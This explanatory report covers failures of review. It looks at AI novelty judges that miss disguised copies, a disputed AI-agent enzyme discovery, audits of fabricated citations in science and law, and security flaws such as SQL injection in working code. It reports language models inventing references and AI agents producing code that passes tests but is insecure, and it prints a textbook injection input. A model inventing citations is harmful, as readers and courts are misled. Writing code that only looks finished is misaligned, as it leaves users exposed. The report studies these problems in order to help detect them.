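Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51.3 with search and 88.8 with the source supplied. The ratio of these scores suggests that its search found about 58% of the sources, compared with the 77% estimated earlier for GPT-4o. Both models searched the same index for the same papers, so gaps in the index can't explain the difference. More likely, GPT-4o wrote better queries or was better at keeping the right papers.

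These estimates assume that the model recognizes copies equally well in both set-ups and never flags a copy because of the wrong paper. If it sometimes flags a copy because of the wrong paper, the search found the source less often than the estimates suggest.

All 480 proposals were copies, so this test could not measure false alarms, and a check that flagged every proposal would have scored 100%.

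### What newer models changed

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues measured false alarms in seven existing novelty checks, including the one from Si and colleagues. Most of these checks use a language model as a judge, and the researchers ran them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than those in the 2024 systems.

The researchers started with 95 machine-learning papers too recent for the judge to have seen in training. An AI model wrote four disguised copies of each paper, 380 in total, ranging from a simple change of voice to a rewrite that starts from a different theory. Each check compared a copy with a pool of up to 20 papers that included its source. The researchers then repeated the check without the source. A check that works by recognising the source should now pass the copy as original.

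They also tried 400 AI-generated ideas containing something that was new relative to the pool and that other researchers later published. An AI model decided which ideas qualified. The table shows the four checks that came with a clear pass-or-fail rule, and ClaimNov, which the researchers built themselves.

| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Still rejected without the source (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
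| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check from Si and colleagues rejected every copy, but also nearly everything else. The same procedure had discarded about 1% of proposals in 2024. The newer judge may be stricter, or the small pool of closely related papers may have made every proposal look familiar. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a check's behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour with another model or collection of papers.

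Some copies were also caught for the wrong reason. The AI Scientist's check rejected all 380 copies but listed the true source for only 292, even though it could list up to three papers for each. AutoResearchClaw, which compares wording, raised no false alarms but missed most of the disguised papers.

CoI-Agent and ClaimNov did well on both counts, and the difference between them is too small to be sure which is better. ClaimNov breaks a proposal into two or three claims and finds the closest earlier claims to each. The judge reads this list before giving a verdict. When the researchers replaced the list with the nearest abstracts, the judge rejected 11.8% of the later-published ideas, up from 1.5%.

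Current models can very reliably recognise a disguised paper when it is one of 20 in front of them. Finding it among millions is a separate task, and Liu and colleagues say that results from their fixed pools are little evidence of how well models would do it. If a search still found only 77% of sources, a judge that recognised 97% of copies when given the source would catch about 75% overall.

Partial borrowing is harder to trace than wholesale copying. Liu and colleagues took 100 new ideas and added a contribution from a known paper to each. ClaimNov correctly accepted 91 of them, since most of the content was new, but it ranked the source paper first in only 25 cases. A much simpler ranking by shared keywords did so in 74. However, these proposals stated the borrowed contribution explicitly, and keyword ranking might miss the source if a proposal renamed it.

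Judges do far worse when they have to decide whether an idea is novel in general, with no particular source to recognise. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked six language models which idea in a pair was more novel. In one set of pairs, one idea came from an ICLR 2026 paper whose reviewers had praised its originality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the other in a single attempt. The researchers assumed the human idea was more novel.

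Small changes in the question greatly changed the answers. One version told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower without the mention of reviewers, falling below 50%. This inconsistency is a serious problem even if the researchers are wrong about which ideas are more novel, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

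Giving the judges five relevant abstracts improved some by up to 16 points and did nothing for others. One judge had agreed with human reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel, but after seeing a paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. With unlimited web searches, the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.78 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives novel and unoriginal ideas equal weight. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 points higher with five abstracts, at a tenth of the cost.

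A computer science professor did much better than the models on a small set of hard cases. Sternlicht and colleagues gave the professor 30 pairs of ideas, including 25 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, without saying where the ideas came from. The professor preferred the human idea every time. The professor spent about ten minutes on each pair and gave written reasons, citing earlier work where relevant.

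A judge's written reasons offer little protection against a wrong novelty rating. Schopf and Färber had models rate the novelty of research ideas, giving them an average of 25 related papers per idea. The models' reasons were much like those of human reviewers, but their scores differed substantially from the reviewers' scores.

Some newer scoring methods also directly raise a near-copy's novelty score when a search misses its source. *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) bases 70% of an idea's novelty score on how little it resembles the papers that Semantic Scholar returns. If the search misses the paper that the idea nearly copies, that part of the score goes up.

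### When nobody has published the source

A literature search cannot find work that researchers have kept private. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The system includes a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

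About 950 agents worked on the search for 21 hours. According to the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), one agent noticed the repeats beside an unusual enzyme, compared them with known families, searched the literature and passed the system to human scientists as new. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology.

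Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had already found the same pattern. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had not published the work but had discussed it with Claude. The agent's literature search could not have found the work, and an outside expert could have known about it only by hearing of it privately.

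In the CNN story *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations with Claude but did not allege deliberate copying. Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic denied having learned from Mestre's conversations. Its paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), adds that transcripts of the agents' sessions show Claude spotting the repeats by examining the DNA sequences directly. If so, the overlap could well be an independent rediscovery, which is common in science. But the transcripts would not show why Anthropic's scientists chose to look at this family of enzymes, and Mestre suspects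 more human guidance in that choice.

Other biologists doubted that the result was much of a discovery, whoever found it first. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, cites a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that odd clusters of genes and repeats are often easy to find, and that the real discovery is working out what they do. Nobody yet knew what this cluster did. Mestre said he would stop using Claude.

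## How do invented citations get past reviewers, editors and lawyers?

The AI-detection company GPTZero found 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference where three to five experts review each paper. A fabricated citation should be much easier to expose than a near-copy, because anyone can look up a reference in a minute or two. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the 100 by what was wrong with them.

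Sixty-six of the invented citations had nothing in common with any real work. Another 27 mixed true and false details. One of these credits a paper on power-system controls to nine engineers who did publish together in 2020, but under a different title. Four more included a working link to someone else's paper, so a reviewer who clicked would reach a real article and might not notice it was the wrong one.

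A few of the invented citations were recognizable as fake without being looked up. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another as "John Smith and Jane Doe". The reviewers missed these too, which suggests that nobody read those reference lists closely.

Ansari also reports that all 100 citations combined two kinds of deception. That finding means little, because the method gave each citation both a primary and a secondary label. One person also did all the labelling.

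A language model that writes references from memory builds them from names, title words and venues that often occur together in a field, as Xu, Qiu and colleagues explain in *GhostCite* (2026). The title therefore suits the topic, and the authors are often people who work on it. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, the models invented between 14% and 95% of them. The names can also reassure readers because they often belong to well-published researchers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that the real researchers credited in invented references have 69% more publications than the people credited in comparable genuine references.

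In a survey of 97 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them. Spot checks often miss invented citations because most of the affected NeurIPS papers contained only one or two. A reviewer who looks up five of a paper's 39 references at random has a 13% chance of finding a fabricated one if there is only one, and a 24% chance of finding at least one if there are two.

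Editors can be just as careless with their own references. In an editorial by the editors of a higher-education journal, at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or listed the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's page *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

### How a citation checker works

Automatic checkers mostly follow the same four steps:

1. **Parse.** Software finds the reference list, splits it into entries, and picks out the title, authors, venue and year of each.
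2. **Look up.** It searches for the title in several databases, and sometimes on the open web.
3. **Match loosely.** It compares the cited title with the closest titles it found, allowing for small differences.
4. **Confirm by hand.** A person investigates the references that still have no match.

If every search fails, Xu and colleagues' checker has a language model reread the original entry in case the software parsed it badly, and then searches again.

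Loose matching is necessary because genuine references contain typing errors and scanning errors. A common measure is

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other ÷ length of the longer title)

With a threshold of 0.9, an 80-character title can differ from the real one by up to eight characters. Xu and colleagues found that 0.4% of citations in real papers scored 0.9 or below, compared with 50.3% of model-generated citations.

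A stricter matching threshold leaves more references to check by hand. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, accepted only perfect matches, which left about five to ten per paper. But a looser threshold lets through more fabricated references. Of the 13 that İlter confirmed in survey papers, eight had titles that partly matched a real work.

Links can mislead a checker in the same way they can mislead a reviewer. One reference in İlter's audit gives the correct arXiv number for a paper called "Self-Refine", but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. (arXiv is the main repository for computer science and physics papers that may not yet have passed peer review.) A checker that only tests whether the number works would accept it. Comparing authors ought to expose such references, but İlter's automatic comparison flagged only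 two of the nine that mixed real and invented details.

Checking citations by hand is slow. Sixteen people spent about a month checking the 2,530 citations that Xu and colleagues' software had flagged, and judged 739 of them invalid. *Testing Our Foundations*, a computing-education audit, found only 30 fabrications among 464 candidates.

Sakai and colleagues found that counting a paper's flagged references helps in deciding which papers to check first. About 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained a fabrication, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. Parsing errors rarely affect several references in one list, so several flags are much stronger evidence of fabrication than one.

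### What the audits found

Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from four repositories: arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (mostly social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles). After several rounds of searching and repair, a small share of references still had no match. Some of these were genuine, so the researchers did not call any single reference invented. They measured how common unmatched references had been before language models came into wide use, and counted only the rise since then:

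estimated inventions = unmatched references now − unmatched references expected from the earlier rate

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend held until December, the four repositories received 146,932 invented references in 2025.

The subtraction cancels errors that stay constant, such as a gap in the databases, but not errors that grow. If authors began to cite more obscure but genuine material after 2022, some of the excess would be real references. But the method also misses invented references that attach the wrong authors to a real title.

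Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, tried to identify individual fabricated references. They collected the references from about 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central and kept those with a PubMed number, which should lead to a record in the PubMed index. Software compared each reference with the record for its number and flagged mismatches. Filters then removed parsing errors and garbled versions of real titles. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated only if they could not find it in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar.

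Two other audits looked at conferences. Sakai and colleagues covered three language technology series, including ACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Bienz and colleagues covered the 2021 and 2025 editions of four high-performance computing conferences. The 2021 editions predate ChatGPT.

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rise in unmatched titles in four repositories | 146,932 references in 2025 (estimate) |
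| Topaz and colleagues | Titles found nowhere, among 97.1 million references with a PubMed number | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers, January 2023 to February 2026 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers with at least one confirmed fabrication, out of 17,842 | 20 papers in 2024, 275 in 2025 |
| Bienz and colleagues | Titles absent from the place cited, including reworded titles of real papers | None in 2021, 38 references in 13 of 353 papers in 2025 |

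All four audits found a steep rise in invented references. In the biomedical audit, about one paper in 2,828 contained one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. None of the audits can prove that AI produced a particular reference, and Topaz and colleagues mention other possible causes, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research). But the timing makes AI the most likely main cause, and Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI use.

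### Why the totals differ so much

The two largest audits produced different counts even for the same repository, PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

In late 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked an average of 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of the checked references were fabricated. The other audit's rate of 0.27% is about twenty times higher.

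The PubMed numbers probably explain much of this. An invented paper has no PubMed record, so a reference to it will usually have no number, though an author, a model or a publisher's software may attach a wrong one. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no number. Most of these were websites, books and other material that PubMed doesn't index, but invented references would tend to be among them too. The gap would close if only about 1.1% of the excluded references were invented. The filters may also have removed some actual fabrications.

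Estimates of how common invented citations are depend on the definition used. GPTZero scanned 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers and found fabricated references in about 1% of them. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that roughly 5% of papers from the same conference contained at least two such references, but it also counts references that give a real work a substantially wrong list of authors.

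The conference audits report the share of papers with at least one invented citation, which is always larger than the share of references that are invented. Thirteen of 353 papers is 3.7%, the same percentage that Sakai and colleagues found at EMNLP 2025. The match is partly luck, because they checked only references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in their field, and stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fabrication.

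### Why a good checker still raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a checker catches every fabrication and wrongly flags only one genuine reference in 1,000. On the 97.1 million references in the *Lancet* audit, it would flag the 4,046 fabrications along with about 97,000 genuine references. Its precision would be

4,046 ÷ (4,046 + 97,000) ≈ 4%

For even half of its flags to be right, the checker could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine reference in 24,000.

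Topaz and colleagues did much better by applying several filters in a row. Three reviewers judged a sample of 500 entries without seeing the software's results, and put its precision at 91%. At that precision, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged entries would be mistakes. But each filter can also discard fabrications, and four filters that each kept 90% of them would together keep only 66%. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabrications their filters missed.

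The same checker would be much more useful at some venues than at others. If it raised one false alarm per 1,000 references, it would flag 3.8% of papers that have 39 references and no fabrications. At the biomedical rate for early 2026, 10,000 papers would include 36 with a fabrication and about 380 flagged by mistake, so fewer than one in ten flagged papers would contain a fabrication. At the EMNLP 2025 rate, about half of flagged papers would.

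Checkers that anyone can download are far less accurate than this. When Badalova and Mayr tested five of them, HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 of the 33 faulty references. RefChecker missed only one but wrongly flagged 36 of the 71 genuine references. Russinovich and colleagues built RefChecker and used it for their audit, so false alarms may account for part of their high NeurIPS figure. However, Badalova and Mayr's test covered only three documents, and some of its faulty references were real works with wrong details.

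### Why courts catch inventions that reviewers miss

In 2025 a Cleveland lawyer filed a brief in a lawsuit against the city. About two weeks later the city told the federal court that four of the cases she cited did not exist and that some of her quotations were not in the decisions she cited for them. The court could not find the four cases with standard research tools and told her to supply copies or explain why she couldn't. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she at first refused to admit that the cases did not exist and offered three other cases. She then confirmed that she had used AI.

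The court fined her $7,500. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely for this and other misconduct, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

The city had a good reason to check, because every invented case weakened its opponent's argument. Exposing one can also pay. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay opposing counsel up to $10,000 after finding fictitious citations in three filings. Peer reviewers get no such reward for looking up references.

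Lawyers also have a better reference collection to check citations against. Legal databases hold nearly all published US court decisions, so a failed search for a case is much stronger evidence that it was invented than a failed search for an obscure workshop paper.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, regard science as the field where invented citations are easiest to catch, and list legal filings among the areas where checking is harder. This ranking seems wrong for citations of published cases, at least when an opponent reads the filing, but it may well be right for unpublished decisions or uncontested filings.

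Peer review lets most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Authors sometimes drop references for unrelated reasons, so reviewers and editors probably caught fewer than the remaining 15%. Moderators at arXiv, who do not systematically check references, let through an estimated 78.8%.

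No comparable figure exists for courts, because the records cover only invented citations that somebody noticed. The largest collection is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

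The number of new cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". The fall may turn out smaller than it looks, because he may still find more decisions from recent months. The database grew by about 1,620 decisions between the two reports, but the quarterly counts for 2026 add up to only 1,390, so he has probably been adding older decisions as he finds them.

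A smaller UK list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Many of the people caught in Britain are representing themselves, but professionals make the same mistake. A senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, and the Guardian understands that it came from an AI answer in an internet search (report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, 2026).

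### Real sources that do not support the claim

Besides citing four invented cases, the Cleveland brief misrepresented the significance of seven real ones. A search for missing cases would not have found those misrepresentations. Similarly, Charlotin's database records one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones in *Munir*, a British immigration case.

An unsupported citation has the correct title, authors and date, so a checker that compares them with a database will pass it. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) ranks citation problems by how hard they are to detect, and detecting those at the hardest level often requires the full text of the source and an analysis of its meaning.

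Reading one source to settle a suspicion is manageable, but reading every source a paper cites takes far longer. At ten minutes per source (a guess, and optimistic for a long court judgment), 39 references would take six and a half hours. The checker also has to decide how much support is enough, since a source may support only a weaker version of the claim, or the same claim about a different group of patients.

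In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that the quotations in his filing did not exist, the lawyer submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

Zhao and colleagues believe that unsupported citations are more common than invented ones, though they did not count them. Better tools could widen the difference, because some AI research assistants copy each reference from a database record they find and so have little opportunity to invent one. Tay, a university librarian who tested 100 references, found that such tools almost never invent sources but still cite real papers for claims the papers do not support. Bienz and colleagues could not get a 2025 version of ChatGPT to produce a completely fabricated citation,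 although its references still had wrong authors and broken identifiers.

Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17–33% of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

A fall in the number of invented cases, like the one in Charlotin's figures, does not show that citations have become more reliable overall, because some authors may have moved from errors that a database search can catch to ones that it can't.

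### When inventions enter the indexes

Search engines such as Google Scholar create entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. This is useful for old books and reports that have never been online, but it also means that an invented paper can get an entry once somebody cites it. Zhao and colleagues found that entries leading to no real publication have become much more common since 2024.

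This weakens their own check. They accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. That is a sensible way to protect genuine but obscure works, but if several authors copy the same invented citation, it also passes the test, and the audit no longer counts it as invented.

If a quarter of fabricated citations already had an entry in the index, even a perfect search would catch only the other three quarters. Searching more databases reduces false alarms, but it also makes a fabricated citation more likely to match an entry. A checker can avoid some of these matches by requiring the work itself, or a publisher's record of it, and ignoring entries that come only from other papers' references.

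Some invented citations spread to other papers. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, Maxim Topaz said that 18 of the 30 references in one paper from the biomedical audit were fake, and that other papers already cite some of them. One of the invented NeurIPS references, to a paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had also appeared in an early version of an unrelated paper about medical imaging. Ansari suspects that a language model learned it from there, but the NeurIPS paper's authors could also have copied it themselves, and the evidence would be the same.

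Someone can also create the missing work after the citation is invented, much as attackers can publish malicious code under the name of a software package that a model invented. Bienz and colleagues traced one cited title to an unfinished paper with empty figures on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a manuscript. Someone uploaded it on the day of the submission deadline for the paper that cited it. The account has since added 40 similar papers.

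Corrections would limit the spread of invented citations, but they are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* did more than most, retracting an article and writing to the six scholars it had falsely cited.

### What journals, conferences and arXiv now require

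Early rules mostly required authors to disclose AI use, as *Nature*, *Science* and the engineering publisher IEEE all do. These rules have done little to stop invented references. All four conferences in the audit by Bienz and colleagues had such a rule, but no author reported using AI to generate citations. One paper contained a link with a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, though its authors had reported using AI only for grammar.

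Some conferences now check whether cited work exists. The chairs of ACL 2026 ran an automatic check on papers they had already accepted, had experts confirm each flagged reference, and rejected more than 100 papers that cited nonexistent work. ACL later decided that the authors would have to use the normal resubmission process. GPTZero announced that its software would check every reference in EMNLP 2026 submissions. Senior committee members examine the flagged entries, and a single unverifiable reference can get a paper rejected and all its authors barred from that year's conference and the next.

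With penalties that severe, the human check is essential, because an "unverifiable" reference could be a genuine thesis or workshop paper that no database lists. Authors can supply a copy, and Bienz and colleagues suggest that venues should require one for references that are hard to find.

After GPTZero's findings, the NeurIPS board said that it was "actively monitoring developments". The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) took this as a sign that the leadership was unsure what to do with the affected papers.

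In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit work with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and comments the model left in the text. Once the ban ends, arXiv will take an author's papers only after another venue has accepted them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses, according to CERN Courier (2026). Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

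According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues recommend that journals check citations automatically at submission and search papers already in print for invented ones. Computing costs should not be an obstacle, since Russinovich and colleagues checked one conference's papers for about four cents each, not counting the time people need to settle doubtful cases.

Almost all of these rules concern whether a source exists. One US state's courts go further and now require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library.

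## Why do reviewers miss security flaws in code that works?

Ordinary tests check that a program does what its users want, and seldom whether an attacker could make it do something else as well.

The reference that would expose the flaw may be a library's documentation, as with `os.path.join`, or a catalogue of past mistakes. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) records specific flaws in specific products. Sometimes the reviewer needs to know who might attack the system and what they can already reach, and often nobody has written this down. Writing customers' email addresses to a log file does little harm if only the database's administrators can read the log, but a lot if the whole company can.

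### A query that passes its tests

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked developers to review a Java program that includes a method for looking up an employee's level in the company. The method builds a database query by joining pieces of text. In simplified form:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + employeeID + "'"
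```

If the ID is 42, the query selects the employee whose ID is '42', and the method returns that person's level. An unknown ID produces an error. A tester who tries both will conclude that the method works.

Now suppose somebody enters `' OR '1'='1` as the ID. The query becomes:

```
SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The first quotation mark in the input closes the ID early, and the rest becomes part of the command. Since '1'='1' is always true, the database returns every employee. The method reads the first record, so it gives a real employee's level to someone who never supplied a valid ID. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of database queries. With other inputs, attackers can sometimes copy or delete whole tables.

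A reviewer who misses the flaw may not know that the database receives a single piece of text, with nothing to mark where the programmer's part ends and the user's part begins. Once the reviewer knows this, they can see that the fix is to send the two parts separately. The programmer writes `WHERE id = ?` and passes the ID alongside, so the database treats whatever the user typed as a value. Someone who had only memorised the attack might ban quotation marks instead, which would interfere with searches for employees called O'Brien.

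### What human reviewers find

In Braz and colleagues' experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, each reviewed a program of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations. They were not told that the study was about security. Eighty of them reviewed a version containing the unsafe query. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepts a number without checking its range, so a user can gain an advantage by entering a negative number.

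After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe database query | 52 of 80 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 | 7 | 45 |

SQL injection is a textbook attack, and many of those who spotted it said they had met it before. The attack using a negative number is arguably simpler, since it takes no knowledge of databases, yet two thirds of the reviewers missed it. They had no familiar pattern to match it to, so they had to think of the attack themselves. In their explanations, they mentioned inattention and a focus on other aspects of the code more often than a lack of knowledge. Eight people mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug to check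 that participants were making an effort.

Some reviewers might have found the security flaw later because they looked again, not because they were warned. A second look seems unlikely to explain most of the finds, because none of the 70 people who had missed the ordinary bug the first time found it the second time. But the warning may also have drawn their attention away from ordinary bugs.

A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing separate groups. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a 160-line user-registration feature to review. The code has two flaws: it writes a user's password to an error log, and it protects stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. One group got no special instructions. The others were told that the researchers were interested in security, and two of these groups also got a checklist.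 One checklist had 22 items, and the other had seven items that were all relevant to the code. Both included items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with the longer checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
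| The same, with the shorter checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Counting both flaws, the instruction raised the share that reviewers found from 12% to 54%, a very large effect for one sentence. The paper's summary says that the instruction makes reviewers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but eight is a ratio of odds. The share found was about four and a half times as high.

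The instruction to look for security problems contains no new facts about passwords or MD5, so many of the reviewers must have known enough to see the flaws but not been looking for them. The experts whom Gupta and Pruthi told to presume plagiarism also found what earlier reviewers had missed, but they had to find an outside document, whereas most of the developers only had to remember something. Suspicion did not help the developers much when they lacked the relevant knowledge. Of the 16 people who looked for security problems without a checklist and still missed MD5, seven said they lacked the knowledge or experience. The one person who noticed the logged password without any instruction worked for a bank that warns its staff about that mistake.

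It is more surprising that the checklists made no clear difference, since they supplied the missing rule. Perhaps a general question about encryption doesn't help someone who has never heard that MD5 is weak. The groups were also so small that the shorter checklist could have raised detection of MD5 by about 25 points, or lowered it, without the experiment reliably showing the difference.

Suspicious reviewers may also raise more false alarms. In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, 30 hired developers looked for vulnerabilities in a small web application that had seven known ones. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers did not necessarily do better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that did not exist.

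### AI-written code that passes its tests

Researchers now score AI-written code separately on whether it works and whether it is secure. *BaxBench* (2025) asks models to write the server side of 28 small web applications in a range of programming frameworks, for 392 tasks in all. It tests whether each program works and then attacks it. The attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs written by early-2025 models.

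SusVibes tests whether AI agents repeat mistakes that human programmers once made in larger projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Songwen Zhao, Danqing Wang and colleagues built its 186 tasks from open-source Python projects in which someone had fixed a security flaw. For each task, they took the version just before the fix, removed the flawed feature, and had an agent write it from a description of what it should do, along with a general reminder to consider security. The project's existing tests check whether the new code works, and the tests added with the fix check whether it is safe.

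In the set-up that produced the most working code, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet solved 57.0% of the tasks, but its solutions were both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks. So about four in five of the working solutions had a security flaw.

One of these was in Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent had to write the function that checks a password. Its version returns the right result, but for some accounts, such as those with no usable password, it returns immediately instead of doing the usual slow calculation. Django deliberately does that calculation even when a username doesn't exist, so that every failed login takes about the same time. With the agent's version, an attacker can tell from an unusually quick refusal that the account is real. The functional tests check the result but not how long it takes.

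When Songwen Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness each task involved, the share of solutions that both worked and were safe rose only slightly, from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to choose the likely types itself from a full list, the share was 14.5%, but fewer solutions worked at all. These results resemble the result with the human checklists.

Newer models do much better. The security company Endor Labs has run an extended version of SusVibes on them, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports the results for two models from September 2026. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports another test from that summer, funded by the security company Checkmarx, that tried four models on 200 different tasks. Both companies sell security products, so they benefit from bad results.

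| Test | Model | Works | Works and is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SusVibes, 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Endor Labs, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Endor Labs, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| Checkmarx-funded, July 2026 | Four models | 83–95% | 24–36% |

Fable 5.1 produced 156 solutions that passed the functional tests, and 67 of them (43%) were also safe. The share for Claude 4 Sonnet had been about 14% on Endor Labs' public leaderboard, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. So security has improved along with function, though it started very low.

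Haynes concludes that passing tests reveals nothing about whether code is secure, and that accepting code because it passes is like flipping a coin. That comparison fits these tasks, but each one involves code where a human programmer had already made a security mistake. Most everyday code gives fewer chances to make one, so a smaller share of it is probably unsafe.

The fixes are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs looks for signs of this and removes the solutions it judges a model has remembered. According to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), this correction lowered the share of safe solutions from 41.3% to 37.4% for Fable 5.1, and from 46.4% to 32.4% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Remembering an old fix helps if the same flaw turns up again, but not with a flaw that nobody has found yet.

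Fable 5.1 also solved a task that no other model on the board had solved. The task involved a Python library that removes dangerous code from web pages and then converts unusual characters to their ordinary forms. An attacker can write a script's angle brackets in the wide form used in East Asian text. The removal step leaves these brackets in place because they look like plain text, and the conversion then turns them into working code. Fable 5.1 fixed this by putting the conversion first. The order of the two steps is easy to overlook, and either order would pass a test that used only ordinary characters.

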